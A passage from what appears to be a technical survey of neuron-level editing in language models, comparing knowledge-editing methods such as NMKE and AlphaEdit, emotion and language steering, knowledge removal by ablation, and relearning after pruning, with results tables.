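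For each edit, NMKE amplifies the contribution of each neuron in five layers and records how much this raises the log-probability of the target answer. It selects neurons with a positive effect on many prompts and neurons with a large effect on at least one. The number selected depends on how evenly the scores are spread. NMKE then computes AlphaEdit's weight change and applies it only to the selected neurons.

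Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, using a question-answering dataset. The table gives reliability, generality and locality, in that order, as percentages after different numbers of edits.

| Edits so far | NMKE | AlphaEdit | Knowledge neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93, 90, 95 | 99, 98, 97 | 14, 12, 66 |
| 100 | 95, 95, 86 | 99, 95, 86 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 1,000 | 95, 85, 77 | 93, 84, 58 | 0, 0, 0 |
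| 2,000 | 94, 85, 71 | 32, 28, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5,000 | 86, 74, 59 | 2, 2, 0 | – |

AlphaEdit was slightly better for a handful of edits, and the benefit of selecting neurons appeared after about a thousand. NMKE also preserved the model's general abilities for longer, though it still damaged them. With NMKE, the model scored 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after 3,000 edits and 40% after 5,000, compared with zero at both points with AlphaEdit.

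NMKE and AlphaEdit use the same underlying weight change, so the comparison is good evidence that restricting the change to some neurons helps. It's less clear whether it matters which neurons are chosen. NMKE selected about 6,100 to 7,300 neurons per layer, or 42% to 51% of those in a Llama-3-8B layer. Editing a random half might have some of the same benefit because it also changes fewer weights, but the published comparisons don't include a random selection. Leaving many neurons untouched does seem important, because when Liu and colleagues instead scaled every neuron's change by its score, reliability fell to 72% and locality to 19% after 2,000 edits. In GPT2-XL, where AlphaEdit hardly broke down, the two methods had nearly the same results.

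### Changing emotions and languages

Some edits target a broad concept instead of a single fact. In *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of making two models express a chosen emotion. They scaled the neurons found by Dai and colleagues' method, fine-tuned one layer's MLP output weights, clamped a sparse-autoencoder feature, or added a steering vector (the average difference between activations on two sets of sentences). GPT-4 rated the emotion in the output before and after each edit. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each edit succeeded. A dash means the researchers found no suitable feature.

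| Model and layer | Scaled neurons | Fine-tuning | Clamped feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, early | 38 | 39 | – | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, middle | 34 | 26 | 98 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B, late | 47 | 36 | 73 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, early | 46 | 34 | – | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, middle | 45 | 26 | – | 99 |
| Gemma-2-2B, late | 48 | 27 | 96 | 47 |

Methods that act directly on the residual stream did better in almost every case. Han and colleagues report that none of the four methods did much harm to performance on five general benchmarks. But the main score is higher for more intense emotion, whether or not the text makes sense. They note that a very strong clamp on the anger feature makes the model repeat only the word "anger".

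They also tested whether the edits affected the concept or only the word. On one prompt about a pleasant breakfast, they strengthened anger and measured how the average probability of different words changed over the next 20 tokens. In this table, 1 means no change.

| Method | "Anger" | Synonyms | Related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled neurons | × 7 | × 1.8 | × 1.0 |
| Steering vector | × 9 | × 9 | × 20 |
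| Clamped feature | × 1,100 | × 220 | × 54 |

The first two rows are the best comparison because both edits affected "anger" by a similar amount. The steering vector also raised words such as "fury" and "argument", while scaling the neurons hardly did. The text written with scaled neurons still described a good mood but no longer used "happy". Han and colleagues conclude that the neuron method finds patterns of words rather than concepts, which agrees with Niu and colleagues' criticism. A single prompt is weak evidence for this, though the method's low success rates also support it.

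#### Answers in the wrong language

Language models sometimes answer in English when the user has asked for another language. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested whether clamping neurons could correct this. For each target language, they ranked neurons by how well their average activation separated texts in that language from other texts. They then clamped the top and bottom 1,000 neurons, each at its median value on texts in the target language. The prompts stated which language to use.

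The researchers tested four chat models in six languages on question answering and news summaries. The table gives the percentage of answers in the wrong language, before and after the clamp, for some of the most and least successful cases.

| Model and language | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomz 7B, Japanese | 72 → 25 | 85 → 46 |
| Llama-3-8B, Japanese | 7 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Llama-2-13B, Chinese | 44 → 36 | 18 → 31 |
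| Bloomz 7B, Indonesian | 19 → 15 | 13 → 34 |

Xie and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.83%. The simple average of their 48 published results is about 2.5 percentage points, but it falls to 0.8 points without the two Japanese results for Bloomz. Clamping made the problem worse in 13 of the 48 cases. It helped more with questions (4.5 points on average) than with summaries (0.5 points).

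The clamp usually raised the probability of words in the target language. It often failed anyway because a word in the wrong language remained the most probable, and the models always chose the most probable word. The clamp also changed what the models said, so a neuron that distinguishes Japanese texts from others evidently does more than select a language. In Llama-3-8B, 19% of the Japanese answers moved closer in meaning to the reference answer and 18% moved further away.

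Stronger interventions can steer a model's output language more reliably without making the model better at its task. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports that amplifying language neurons in three models steered the output toward nearly all 18 languages. This sometimes improved performance in the amplified language but generally lowered it in others. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found no significant improvement on other tasks from activating or fine-tuning such neurons.

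### Removing knowledge

Ablation seems better suited to removing knowledge than to correcting it, since removal doesn't require supplying a new answer. It is difficult to remove knowledge of one subject and keep the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B by silencing either the neurons with the highest scores for a subject or those with high scores on all the subjects tested. The table gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

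| Neurons silenced | College biology | High school chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| 10 for the subject | 35.5% | 22.7% |
| 50 for the subject | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| 10 general | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 50 general | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Silencing 50 biology neurons left the model with about half of its advantage over guessing. In chemistry, silencing ten neurons brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model had started only 12 points above that level. Silencing ten general neurons made the model produce brackets and other meaningless symbols instead of answers. Someone who chose neurons by their effect on chemistry alone could easily include some of these general neurons and mistake the model's overall failure for successful removal of chemistry knowledge.

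Clamping sparse-autoencoder features at zero may be more selective than ablating neurons, because it removes one direction and leaves each neuron's other functions alone. But it removes only what the autoencoder has captured. The usual procedure adds back the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which may still contain information about the subject. A fixed list of features can also miss the ones that matter for a particular prompt, as it did in the "Mary and John" task.

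#### Relearning

A model may relearn a successfully removed concept if it is trained further. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned the neurons most associated with a concept and retrained the model. To find where the concept had returned, it ranked all neurons by how strongly they activated on the concept and gave the top 100 the highest score, 1.0. Comparing each layer's average score before and after retraining shows whether the concept has moved to other layers.

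This kind of recovery is possible because pruning leaves the rest of the network in place. In the example with Canada's capital, clamping the neuron at zero makes "Paris" the top answer, but "Ottawa" is only one logit behind. A small change to any other neuron active on the prompt can make "Ottawa" the top answer again. The remaining neurons can quickly compensate for the lost ones, as they did when the image classifier DeiT-Base lost over half of its MLP neurons and regained most of its lost accuracy through fine-tuning.

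A pruned model that recovers a concept during retraining may have learned it again from the training data, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the network. DeiT-Base, for example, saw images of every class during fine-tuning. To tell which happened, we can give the same training to a similar model that never learned the concept. If the pruned model recovers in far fewer steps, pruning probably left much of the knowledge in place. We can also retrain the pruned model on data unrelated to the concept. If the concept still returns, the model can't have learned it from the new data.
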